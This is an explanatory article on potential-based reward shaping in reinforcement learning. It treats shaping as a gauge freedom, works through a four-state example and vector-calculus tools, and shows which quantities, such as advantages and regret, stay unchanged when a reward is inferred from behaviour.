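# Potential-based reward shaping as a gauge freedom: what a learned reward does and does not determine

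## What is potential-based reward shaping, and why does it leave the best policy unchanged?

Potential-based reward shaping changes the rewards in a reinforcement-learning problem without changing which behaviour is best. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Often the rewards come too rarely for the agent to learn much, so the designer adds extra ones along the way, but most extra rewards risk changing the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk by assigning each state of the environment a number, called its potential, and adding the change in potential to the reward at each step, with a small correction for the passage of time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these rewards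 never alter the best behaviour, and that no other added reward carries the same guarantee in every environment.

The theorem began as a tool for designing rewards, but it also limits what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards by watching it. Many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, much as a physicist can add a constant to a potential energy without changing any measurement.

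### Decision processes, returns and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s,a,s') that assigns a number to each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

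An agent that follows a policy from a starting state s₀ produces a trajectory: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The return of the trajectory, written G, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ² R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it gives early rewards more weight than late ones (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. We can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues to the next step.

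A small MDP with four states, A, B, C and D, and a discount factor of 0.5 illustrates these definitions. The agent starts in A, where it has two actions: "left" leads to B and "right" leads to C. Both B and C lead only to D, an absorbing state where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward. The reward is 0 for moving from A to B, 1 from A to C, 4 from B to D, and 0 from C to D. Going right gives a higher immediate reward, but going left has a higher return, 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 compared with 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

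The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the best policy here, V(A) = 2, V(B) = 4, and C and D both have value 0. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards, so at A the Q-value of left is 2 and that of right is 1. The advantage of an action, written A(s,a), is its Q-value minus the value of the state (this A is unrelated to state A). Under the best policy, the best action in each state has advantage 0 and every other action has advantage 0 or less. At A, the advantage of right is 1 − 2 = −1.

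Regret is the expected return an agent loses by not acting optimally. In this example, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1, and one that tosses a fair coin at A has a regret of 0.5.

### Why nobody observes the reward

In a textbook problem, the designer writes down the reward function. This is hard for complicated real tasks, so in reward learning people try to infer the function from data instead. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study two common kinds of data: demonstrations of a task and preferences between trajectories. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

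Neither demonstrations nor preferences include rewards. A demonstration is a list of states and actions, and a preference records which of two runs somebody picked. In the four-state example, an observer who sees the agent go left at A a thousand times can conclude that left has at least as high a Q-value as right, but doesn't see the reward of 4 for moving from B to D. The observer assumes that some reward function explains the choices and searches for one that would produce them.

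More data of the same kind reduces noise, but it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that predict the same data. Skalse and colleagues find that several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is easy to accept, such as doubling every reward, which changes the unit of measurement but leaves every choice the same. Shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity, and a much larger one because it adds a free number for almost every state.

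### The shaping formula and the telescoping sum

Let Φ be a potential, meaning any function that gives a number to each state. Shaping replaces the reward function R by

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential Φ of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. A designer would normally choose a Φ that rises towards the goal, so that shaping rewards progress and penalizes retreat. However, the proof holds for any Φ, even one that is badly wrong or arbitrary.

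To see the effect on a return, write down the added terms along a trajectory. The reward at step t enters the return with weight γᵗ, so the additions are:

- at step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- at step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- at step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line cancels the second term in the line below. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, since it folds up like a hand-held telescope. After T steps only the two ends are left:

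γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This already holds for a fragment, a finite piece of a trajectory that may start anywhere. For a whole infinite trajectory, let T grow. With γ below 1 the factor γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and if Φ is bounded it takes the first term with it. What remains is

G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The starting state s₀ is set before the agent acts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount, and whichever policy was best is still best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives this argument and notes that it holds for any transition probabilities and any distribution of starting states. Randomness in the environment makes no difference because the identity holds for each trajectory, and therefore for any average over trajectories.

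If shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, it preserves the full ranking of policies and the margins between them, not just the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the ranking being preserved, because it gets its potential from a model that handles both images and text and can make mistakes. Even if the potential is incorrect, the ranking stays the same.

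There is a second proof, which never mentions trajectories. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, starts from the Bellman equation, the condition that the best policy's Q-values satisfy:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ R(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a') ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again. After regrouping, the equation is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) standing where Q(s,a) stood. The shaped Q-values are thus the old ones less Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the action that had the highest Q-value still has it.

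The telescoping argument relies on two conditions. The potential must be bounded, which is automatic when there are finitely many states, and in tasks that end, it should be zero at every terminal state. Otherwise, a run that stops after T steps leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on when and where the run stopped, and the agent may be able to influence both. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the terminal condition to Grześ (2017) and treats both conditions as later qualifications to the 1999 theorem. However, Klassen's slides already list similar requirements for undiscounted problems: every policy must reach an absorbing state with probability 1, and the identities for V and Q need a potential of zero there.

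### What the 1999 theorem says in each direction

In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, they had rediscovered a similar result that Porteus established in 1975 under the name of the transformation method. They also added a partial converse, which is more surprising.

The converse needs careful wording. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection that borrows the theorem, gives it as follows. Suppose that an added reward F(s,a,s') cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any Φ. Then there exist some transition probabilities and some reward function R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. A designer who knows nothing about the environment, and wants a guarantee, has to use a potential. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also safe, but that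 rescales the reward and gives the agent no guidance.)

The theorem shows that only potential-based bonuses are safe for *all* transition dynamics. People sometimes take it to mean that every useful bonus has to come from a potential, but Bahrpeyma objects that other bonuses may do no harm in a particular environment or under extra assumptions. Jenner and colleagues later proved a stronger converse, which requires the bonus to be safe only across a much smaller range of possible dynamics.

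Suppose that, in the four-state example, a designer adds a bonus of 3 to the step from A to C and changes nothing else. The return of right rises from 1 to 4, which makes right better than left. No potential can produce this bonus alone. With Φ(D) = 0, the lack of a bonus from B to D requires Φ(B) = 0, and the lack of one from A to B then requires Φ(A) = 0. A bonus of 3 from A to C therefore requires 0.5 × Φ(C) = 3, so Φ(C) = 6. The step from C to D must then have a penalty of 6, which comes one step later and is discounted by one half, so it cancels the bonus of 3. The best action changes because the designer left out this penalty.

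### Bonuses that changed the task

The best-known failure of this sort comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a simulated rider to balance and travel to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

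Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states with the goal at one end. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If we add 3 to every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each pair of moves then gains 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever will eventually collect more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 per state towards the goal fixes this by adding 3 for a step forward and subtracting 3 for a step back, so the pair totals −2, the same as without shaping.

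Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this type to rewards that do not come from a potential. They also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, and reported in the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that these potentials substantially reduced learning time.

The mistake is still easy to reproduce. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids in which they could see only the cells around them. Some agents received a naive progress bonus, which rewarded each rise in Φ but did not penalise falls. The rises and falls in Φ are equal on any closed loop, so the bonus for each circuit adds up to half of the total movement in Φ. For an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells, a loop of six actions including the turns, they calculate a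 discounted total of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. In 20 runs with the naive bonus, no agent learned the task. This failure does not by itself prove that the best policy had changed, but the calculation shows why going round in circles could seriously compete with reaching the goal.

A loop can earn a positive shaping reward under a potential. A loop of L steps that begins and ends in s collects (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) in shaping rewards, which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about single steps, any of which may carry a positive shaping reward. The agent still gains nothing by looping. Without the loop, its shaping rewards from s onwards add up to −Φ(s). With the loop, it first collects (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) and then the same −Φ(s), which the L-step delay discounts to −γᴸΦ(s), so the total is still −Φ(s).

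### Three rewards for one agent

Because the potential is arbitrary, the four-state example has infinitely many alternative reward functions. Even with Φ(D) fixed at zero, the potentials of the other three states can be chosen freely, and the problem has only four rewards. Two choices of potential show how different the resulting rewards can look. The "original rewards" are the ones given earlier.

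For the first alternative, set the potential of each state equal to its value under the best policy: 2 for A, 4 for B, and 0 for C and D. The formula gives

- A to B: 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0
- A to C: 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −1
- B to D: 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = 0
- C to D: 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0

Each action's reward is now its advantage, hence the name advantage form. Klassen points out that this choice of potential makes the best policy's value zero in every state.

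The second alternative, the shifted form, sets Φ(C) = −8 and every other potential to zero. This changes the rewards only for the two steps into and out of C. The reward for the step from A to C becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−8) − 0 = −3, and the reward for the step from C to D becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 8 = 8.

| Reward function | A→B | A→C | B→D | C→D | Return of left | Return of right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
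| Original | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage form | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shifted form | 0 | −3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The returns match the telescoping sum. In the advantage form, both are lower by Φ(A) = 2. In the shifted form, both are unchanged because Φ(A) = 0. The return for left is exactly 1 higher than the return for right in every row.

The rows give very different descriptions of the agent. Under the original rewards, it passes up a small immediate gain for going from A to C in order to get a larger one later. In the advantage form, there are no gains, only a penalty for the wrong turn. In the shifted form, the largest reward is for going from C to D, a step that an agent acting optimally from A never takes. Yet in all three cases the agent goes left at A and favours left equally strongly. Since its behaviour does not distinguish these reward functions, which statements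 about what it "wants" are true of all three?

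## In what sense is shaping a gauge transformation?

When a theory contains more numbers than any experiment can measure, physicists call the surplus a gauge freedom. A gauge transformation changes a description without changing anything the description is meant to determine. A quantity is gauge-invariant if it stays the same under every such transformation, and gauge-dependent otherwise. The original, advantage and shifted forms of the reward fit this pattern, since their numbers differ but they all put left ahead of right by 1.

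### Voltage and the Lagrangian

Voltage is the simplest case. Every point in a circuit has an electric potential, but a voltmeter measures only the difference in potential between its two probes. Engineers usually set the potential of the ground to zero. If they set it to 1,000 volts instead and raised every other potential by the same amount, the differences would stay the same, and so would every current, force and meter reading. "This wire is at 5 volts" therefore has a meaning only once someone has said what counts as zero.

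A closer match to shaping comes from Lagrangian mechanics, a reformulation of Newton's physics. The set of all arrangements a system could be in is called its configuration space. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* (García Etxebarria, 2025) likens this to all the distinct photographs one could take of the system. The Lagrangian, L, is a function that assigns a number to each position and velocity. Its integral over time along a path is the path's action, S, which is unrelated to the actions an agent takes. To find the real motion, we fix where the system starts and ends and look for the path whose action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave S the same to first order.

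Now take any function f of position and time, and add its rate of change, df/dt, to L. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so the new action is

S' = S + f(end) − f(start).

All the paths being compared have the same endpoints, so the action of each one shifts by the same amount and the stationary path stays stationary. For a ball of mass m at height h with upward velocity v, the Lagrangian is ½mv² − mgh, where g is the strength of gravity. Choosing f = ch, for any constant c, adds its time derivative, cv, to the Lagrangian. The new term depends on the direction of travel, but the ball falls exactly as before.

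### From mechanics to rewards

The change in S has the same form as the telescoping sum for shaping, and Jenner and colleagues turn the resemblance into a dictionary:

| Lagrangian mechanics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Configuration space | State space |
| Motion of the system | Optimal trajectory |
| Lagrangian | Reward function |
| Action of a path | Return of a trajectory |
| Gauge transformation | Potential-based shaping |

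To make the last row precise, they define the discounted time derivative of a function f as γf(t+1) − f(t), so the shaping term is the discounted time derivative of Φ along the trajectory. Shaping shifts the return by a constant, just as adding df/dt to the Lagrangian shifts the action by a constant. The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the returns of two reward functions differ by a constant k on all trajectories from a state s exactly when shaping with Φ(s) = −k turns one into the other.

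*Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses the term "gauge freedom" for the special case in which the potential is the same in every state. Adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c but leaves all advantages and all differences in value between states unchanged. Value here plays the role of voltage in the earlier example. General shaping can shift the value of each state by a different amount, which changes the differences in value between states.

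### Gradient, return and curl

Jenner and colleagues also build a version of vector calculus for rewards, which can be used to check whether a given bonus is a shaping term. They start from a graph with a point for each state and an arrow for each transition that might be possible. Some arrows may have probability zero in a particular environment, but every transition that can occur has an arrow. The graph therefore represents partial knowledge of the dynamics. For example, if a grid has walls in unknown places, the graph has arrows between neighbouring cells and none between distant ones.

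In this calculus, the gradient turns a number for each state into a number for each arrow:

(grad Φ)(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Shaping adds a gradient to the reward. This gradient differs from the usual gradient on a graph, Φ(s') − Φ(s), only by including the discount factor. The line integral of a reward function along a trajectory is the return.

In physics, a force is conservative if the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route, as with gravity. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. For finite fragments, the comparison only makes sense if they share the same start, end and length, because discounting makes the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) depend on the number of steps.

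The gradient of a bounded potential is conservative, by the telescoping sum. For the converse, suppose a reward function R is conservative, so that all infinite trajectories from s have the same return, and let Φ(s) be minus that return. A trajectory that begins with the step from s to s' under action a has return R(s,a,s') plus γ times the return from s', so −Φ(s) = R(s,a,s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranging gives R(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the gradient of Φ. A reward function is therefore conservative exactly when it consists only of shaping from a bounded potential.

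The curl compares two much shorter routes, each two steps long, that start in the same state and end in the same state. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond. The curl of a reward function on a diamond is the return of one route minus the return of the other. A gradient has zero curl on every diamond, so shaping never changes the curl of a reward function. Electromagnetism has the same structure. The magnetic field is the curl of the vector potential, and adding a gradient to the vector potential doesn't change the field.

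### The one number left in the four-state example

The routes A–B–D and A–C–D form a diamond. With a discount factor of 0.5, its curl is

R(A→B) + 0.5 × R(B→D) − R(A→C) − 0.5 × R(C→D).

For the original rewards this is 0 + 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. The advantage form gives 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the shifted form gives 0 + 2 + 3 − 4 = 1.

The curl is the only independent quantity that a change of potential leaves unchanged. The example has four rewards, and we can choose three potentials freely, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 independent number. We can check this by trying to reproduce any other reward function with a curl of 1. We choose Φ(B) and Φ(C) to match its rewards for the two steps into D, and then Φ(A) to match its reward for the step from A to B. The reward for the step from A to C must then match too, because the two curls are equal. The four rewards jointly determine only that left is worth 1 more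 than right.

Shaping leaves more quantities unchanged in a larger problem. A ten-by-ten grid with four deterministic moves in each cell has 400 rewards and 100 potentials. Shaping can change every reward, but 300 independent combinations of the rewards stay the same.

### A stronger converse

The 1999 converse rests on the strong assumption that the designer knows nothing about the environment. The proof therefore has to allow for environments in which any action might lead from any state to any other, such as a grid where an agent can jump from corner to corner. A designer usually knows that such jumps are impossible, and might hope that this knowledge makes other bonuses safe.

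Jenner and colleagues show that it often does not. They call a bonus optimality-preserving on a graph if it leaves the set of best policies unchanged for every environment that fits the graph and every original reward function. All conservative bonuses are optimality-preserving. The converse needs a condition called "distinguishing actions", which requires that whenever arrows lead from one state to two different states, two different actions could lead to them. This means the agent controls which of the two it reaches in at least one possible environment. If the graph meets this condition, only conservative bonuses are optimality-preserving, so the designer still has to use a potential.

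The proof starts with an original reward of zero, under which every policy is optimal. A safe bonus must keep them all optimal, so they must all have the same return under the bonus alone. The proof then considers two infinite trajectories from the same state. Distinguishing actions make it possible to construct an environment where the agent can follow either one with certainty. The two trajectories must therefore have equal returns, so the bonus is conservative.

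The condition is needed. If A had only one action and chance decided between B and C, a bonus for reaching C could not affect any decision, even though no potential produces only that bonus. In the actual example, the agent chooses between B and C, so the condition holds.

A bonus that is not a shaping term can still be harmless for a particular reward function. If we add 0.5 to the original reward for the step from A to C, the return of right rises to 1.5 and left is still best at 2. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows such bonuses. It checks each bonus against the agent's running estimates of value and corrects it only when it would change which actions are best. The paper proves that some of the safe bonuses cannot come from a potential. Such bonuses preserve the best policy but may change the margins,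 as the bonus of 0.5 does by reducing the curl from 1 to 0.5. Shaping preserves both, so it is the closer counterpart of a gauge transformation, which shifts the action of every path equally.

In a second theorem, Jenner and colleagues prove that the curl alone is enough to identify a shaping term if the graph is "diamond-complete", meaning that any two arrows out of the same state can meet again after one more step each. On such a graph, a reward function with zero curl on every diamond is conservative. The proof fills the space between two infinite trajectories with diamonds and adds up their discounted curls. Neighbouring diamonds cancel along their shared sides, and discounting shrinks what remains at the far edge to zero.

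Without diamond-completeness, the curl test can miss a difference in return between two routes. For example, two three-step routes might separate at the start and meet only at the end. No diamond connects them, so the curl is zero whatever the rewards are, but one route can have a much higher return than the other. Ordinary vector calculus has a similar exception for regions with certain kinds of holes.

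### Why the potential has to be bounded

In mechanics, both ends of the path are fixed, but an agent can affect where it ends up. The final term γᵀΦ(s_T) therefore has to vanish, and a potential that grows without limit can prevent this.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate the problem with states on the number line. The agent starts at 0, moves right or left, and keeps going in that direction forever. Only one path leads from a state to any state further out, so no two different fragments have the same start and end. Every reward function on this line is therefore the gradient of some potential, including those that clearly favour one direction.

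For example, let γ = 0.5, with a reward of 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left. The potential can be zero at 0 and everywhere to the left. To the right, the gradient formula gives Φ(1) = 2, Φ(2) = 6, Φ(3) = 14 and so on, roughly doubling each time. The final term γᵀΦ(s_T) is then 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it approaches 2 instead of 0. If the original rewards were all zero, adding this gradient would make the return from always moving right 2 higher than the return from always moving left, even though it has the correct form.

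### Potentials that depend on time

In mechanics, the function f may depend on time as well as position. Carrying this over to rewards gives a shaping term with a potential that changes as the agent acts:

γΦ(s',t+1) − Φ(s,t).

The sum still telescopes, because the potential added on arrival in a state is the same one subtracted on departure. In this way, Jenner and colleagues recover a result that Devlin and Kudenko published in 2012. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on that result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

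The guarantee depends on using the same potential for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it. Suppose an agent in the four-state example enters C while Φ(C) = 0, and the program changes Φ(C) to −8 before calculating the reward for leaving. The agent then receives an extra 8 on departure without the offsetting deduction on arrival. Discounted by one half, this raises the return for going right from 1 to 5, above the 2 for going left.

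Bahrpeyma warns that the same mismatch can occur with replay, in which a program stores past transitions and learns from them again later. If the program updates the arrival potential of a stored transition but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both to the current potential gives ordinary shaping at that moment, but the learning problem then changes slightly as the potential changes.

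Bahrpeyma also narrows the claim for potentials that depend on the learner, such as on its value estimates or stored data. Any invariance then applies to a larger problem whose states include those quantities, and does not necessarily hold for the original problem. This restriction is significant because learned potentials often depend on such quantities.

### Potentials that depend on the action

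A designer may want to give advice about actions as well as states, for instance "turn left here". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed using a potential Φ(s,a), with the shaping term γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), where a' is the next action. Jenner and colleagues derive action-dependent potentials from the analogy by fixing the entire first and last transitions, whereas ordinary shaping requires fixing only the first and last states.

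An agent that is choosing its first action does not hold it fixed. The telescoping sum now leaves −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the choice, and the Q-values become

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

State-based shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state equally, but action-dependent shaping can lower one more than another. In the four-state example, set the potential of going left at A to 3 and every other potential to zero. The Q-value of left falls from 2 to −1 while that of right stays at 1, so an agent that picks the highest Q-value goes right. To recover the best policy, it has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a). Murphy describes action-dependent potentials as valid and more expressive than state-based ones, but this is true only if the agent makes this correction.

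In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential, but their method went wrong on this point. Their agent learns Φ(s,a) during training as a value function for the negative of the advice. Once Φ has settled, γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) equals the advice on average, so the agent receives roughly the reward the adviser intended. They argued that the Q-values are off only by the initial potential Φ₀, so no correction is needed if Φ starts at zero.

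Behboudian (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The Q-value at time t is a sum that starts at time t, so the shaping terms telescope to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the current potential. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first choice. By the time the agent has learned from the advice, Φₜ is no longer zero.

Behboudian tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. With Φₜ added back, the agent did find the best policy. However, when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice, which removed the reason for using the method. Harutyunyan co-authored the paper that Behboudian and colleagues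 submitted on these findings.

Behboudian's alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, adds it to the Q-values when choosing an action, and gradually reduces its weight to zero. This avoids the problem by not using a gauge transformation, so the advice changes behaviour until its weight reaches zero.

### Limits of the analogy

Jenner and colleagues call the analogy "far from perfect". Time in reinforcement learning usually moves in steps, so differences replace derivatives, and results such as the Euler–Lagrange equations, which give a system's motion from its Lagrangian, do not carry over easily. Classical mechanics is also deterministic, while an agent may face random transitions and must maximise an average, although the shaping result still holds in that case.

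In mechanics, adding a constant to f does not change the Lagrangian, because the rate of change of a constant is zero. With discounting (γ < 1), however, adding a constant to Φ changes every reward. For example, if γ = 0.5, lowering the potential of every state by 2 adds 1 to every reward, including the reward for staying in D.

Physical paths also differ from optimal trajectories in that they only have to make the action stationary, so multiplying a Lagrangian by −1 leaves the motion unchanged. Multiplying an agent's rewards by −1 makes its best policy the worst, because the agent maximises its return. The sign of the curl in the four-state example therefore matters, since it shows that the agent should go left.

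The largest gap concerns what physicists usually mean by a gauge theory. In electromagnetism, the potentials belong to a field that changes over time, carries energy and acts on charged particles. The gauge theories of particle physics describe forces by means of such fields. Nothing in a decision process plays this role. Φ follows no equation of motion, and no extra field appears in order to compensate for shaping. The analogy covers only the redundancy in the description, along with the tools for handling it, such as gauge fixing, a rule for picking one description from each equivalent set. (A 2025 proposal for a "moral gauge theory", with a field that translates between moral frameworks, uses the word for a different idea.)

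### Designed and inferred rewards

How well the word "gauge" fits depends on where the reward comes from. When a designer adds shaping, the program receives different numbers and learns from them. Under the shifted form, an agent that tries going right gets −3 and then 8, instead of the original 1 and then 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as adding structure to the reward that can guide exploration. Shaping therefore changes the training signal, even though the problem's solution stays the same. Similarly, connecting a whole laboratory to a 1,000-volt supply is a physical change, even if every meter inside reads the same.

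When an observer infers a reward from behaviour, shaping is more like moving the zero of voltage on paper. Replacing the original rewards with the shifted ones changes nothing about the agent or its environment. Under both versions, the agent should go left at A, and left is better by 1. If the observer reports a reward of 8 for the step from C to D, that number depends on a choice of Φ(C), and another observer with the same data could report 0. This would be true even if a designer had trained the agent on the shifted rewards, because the policy it learned would look the same.

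## Which quantities stay the same under shaping, and which change?

The reward of 8 for the step from C to D depends on the choice of potential, as do many other quantities used to describe an agent. To find out which ones, we can add the shaping term to the reward and work through each quantity's definition. If Φ cancels, the quantity is gauge-invariant; otherwise, two observers with the same data can report different numbers for it.

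### The transformation laws

A prime on R, G, V, Q or A marks the quantity after shaping, while s' is still the next state.

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s'. Φ(s) can be any number unless s is terminal, so for any one step out of s, some potential gives it whatever reward we like. The step from A to C, for example, has a reward of 1, −1 or −3 in the three forms. Neither the sign nor the size of a single reward is therefore gauge-invariant, but the difference between two rewards with the same start and end states is. If a robot gets less reward for running from one room to the next than for walking, shaping adds the same amount to both rewards and leaves the difference unchanged.

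For a fragment of n steps, the telescoping sum gives G' = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on both ends. For a whole trajectory it gives G' = G − Φ(s₀). Averaging this over all trajectories from a state s gives the law for values, and fixing the first action before averaging gives the law for Q-values:

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Both laws hold for every policy, as Skalse and colleagues note in a lemma that collects most of these laws. If the starting state is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average of Φ over the starting states.

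Shaping preserves differences between values that fall by the same amount. The Q-values of two actions in the same state both fall by Φ(s), so their difference does not change. V(s) also falls by Φ(s), so the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) does not change. Regret stays the same because the expected returns of the best policy and the agent's policy fall by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also divides regret by the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies. Shaping does not change this gap, so the ratio stays the same, as it does when every reward is doubled.

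A soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where β > 0 sets how strongly it favours the better actions. The Q-values here are entropy-regularised, meaning that they count randomness in the agent's future choices as a benefit alongside reward. In the Bellman equation, this replaces the maximum over next actions with a soft maximum,

(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s',a')),

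where the sum runs over the actions a'. Lowering every Q-value in s' by Φ(s') lowers the soft maximum by Φ(s'), exactly as it would lower the ordinary maximum. The proof from the Bellman equation therefore still works, and the soft Q-values also fall by Φ(s). This multiplies the weight of every action in s by the same factor, exp(−βΦ(s)), which disappears when we divide by the total to get probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out what this means for fitting a reward to demonstrations: the likelihood of the observed choices is the same for every potential.

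The temporal-difference error is the quantity that many learning programs use to correct their value estimates. It compares the estimate for a state with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

δ = R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s).

If the estimates shift along with the reward, the error stays the same, because the added γΦ(s') cancels the change in the next state's estimate and −Φ(s) cancels the change in the current state's. For the step from A to C, the error is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 with the original rewards and estimates, and −3 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 = −1 with the shifted ones. If the program receives the shifted reward but keeps its old estimates, the error is −3 + 0 − 2 = −5. Estimates do not shift automatically when a designer changes the reward, so shaping can affect the speed of learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) treats shaping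 as a change in the initial Q-values.

The table applies these laws to the four-state example. The values and Q-values are for the best policy, "coin" means tossing a fair coin at A, and the soft-optimal policy has β = 1.

| Quantity | Change under shaping | Original | Advantage form | Shifted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A→C | γΦ(C) − Φ(A) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Return of the fragment C→D | γΦ(D) − Φ(C) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
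| V(B) | −Φ(B) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| V(C) | −Φ(C) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| V(B) − V(C) | Φ(C) − Φ(B) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Q(A,left) | −Φ(A) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected return of coin from A | −Φ(A) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Q(A,left) − Q(A,right) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of right at A | none | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Regret of coin | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft-optimal probability of left | none | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
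| Temporal-difference error for A→C, values shifted too | none | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Variance of the return of coin from A | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Some entries in the upper rows happen to agree between two forms. For example, Q(A,left) is 2 in both the original and the shifted form because Φ(A) is zero in both. But a quantity is invariant only if it stays the same for every potential, and Q(A,left) has a different value in the advantage form.

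### Comparing states and comparing choices

The difference V(B) − V(C) is 4 under the original rewards, 0 in the advantage form and −4 in the shifted form, so shaping can change which state has the higher value. The difference Q(A,left) − Q(A,right) is 1 in all three, because shaping doesn't change which action the agent would choose in a given state or by how much it prefers that action.

An agent at A can prefer going left to B over going right to C without valuing B more than C, because its choice also depends on the reward for each step. Going right is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 in the original form and −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1 in the shifted form. Shaping raises the value of C by 8 and lowers the reward for the step into C by 4, which cancels the increase after discounting. An observer at A sees only the totals, and cannot tell how much of each comes from the step and how much from the state.

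Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the returns of two actions taken in the same state, so the difference between those returns stays the same. It can change the difference between returns from two different starting states, because we can change one state's potential without changing the other's.

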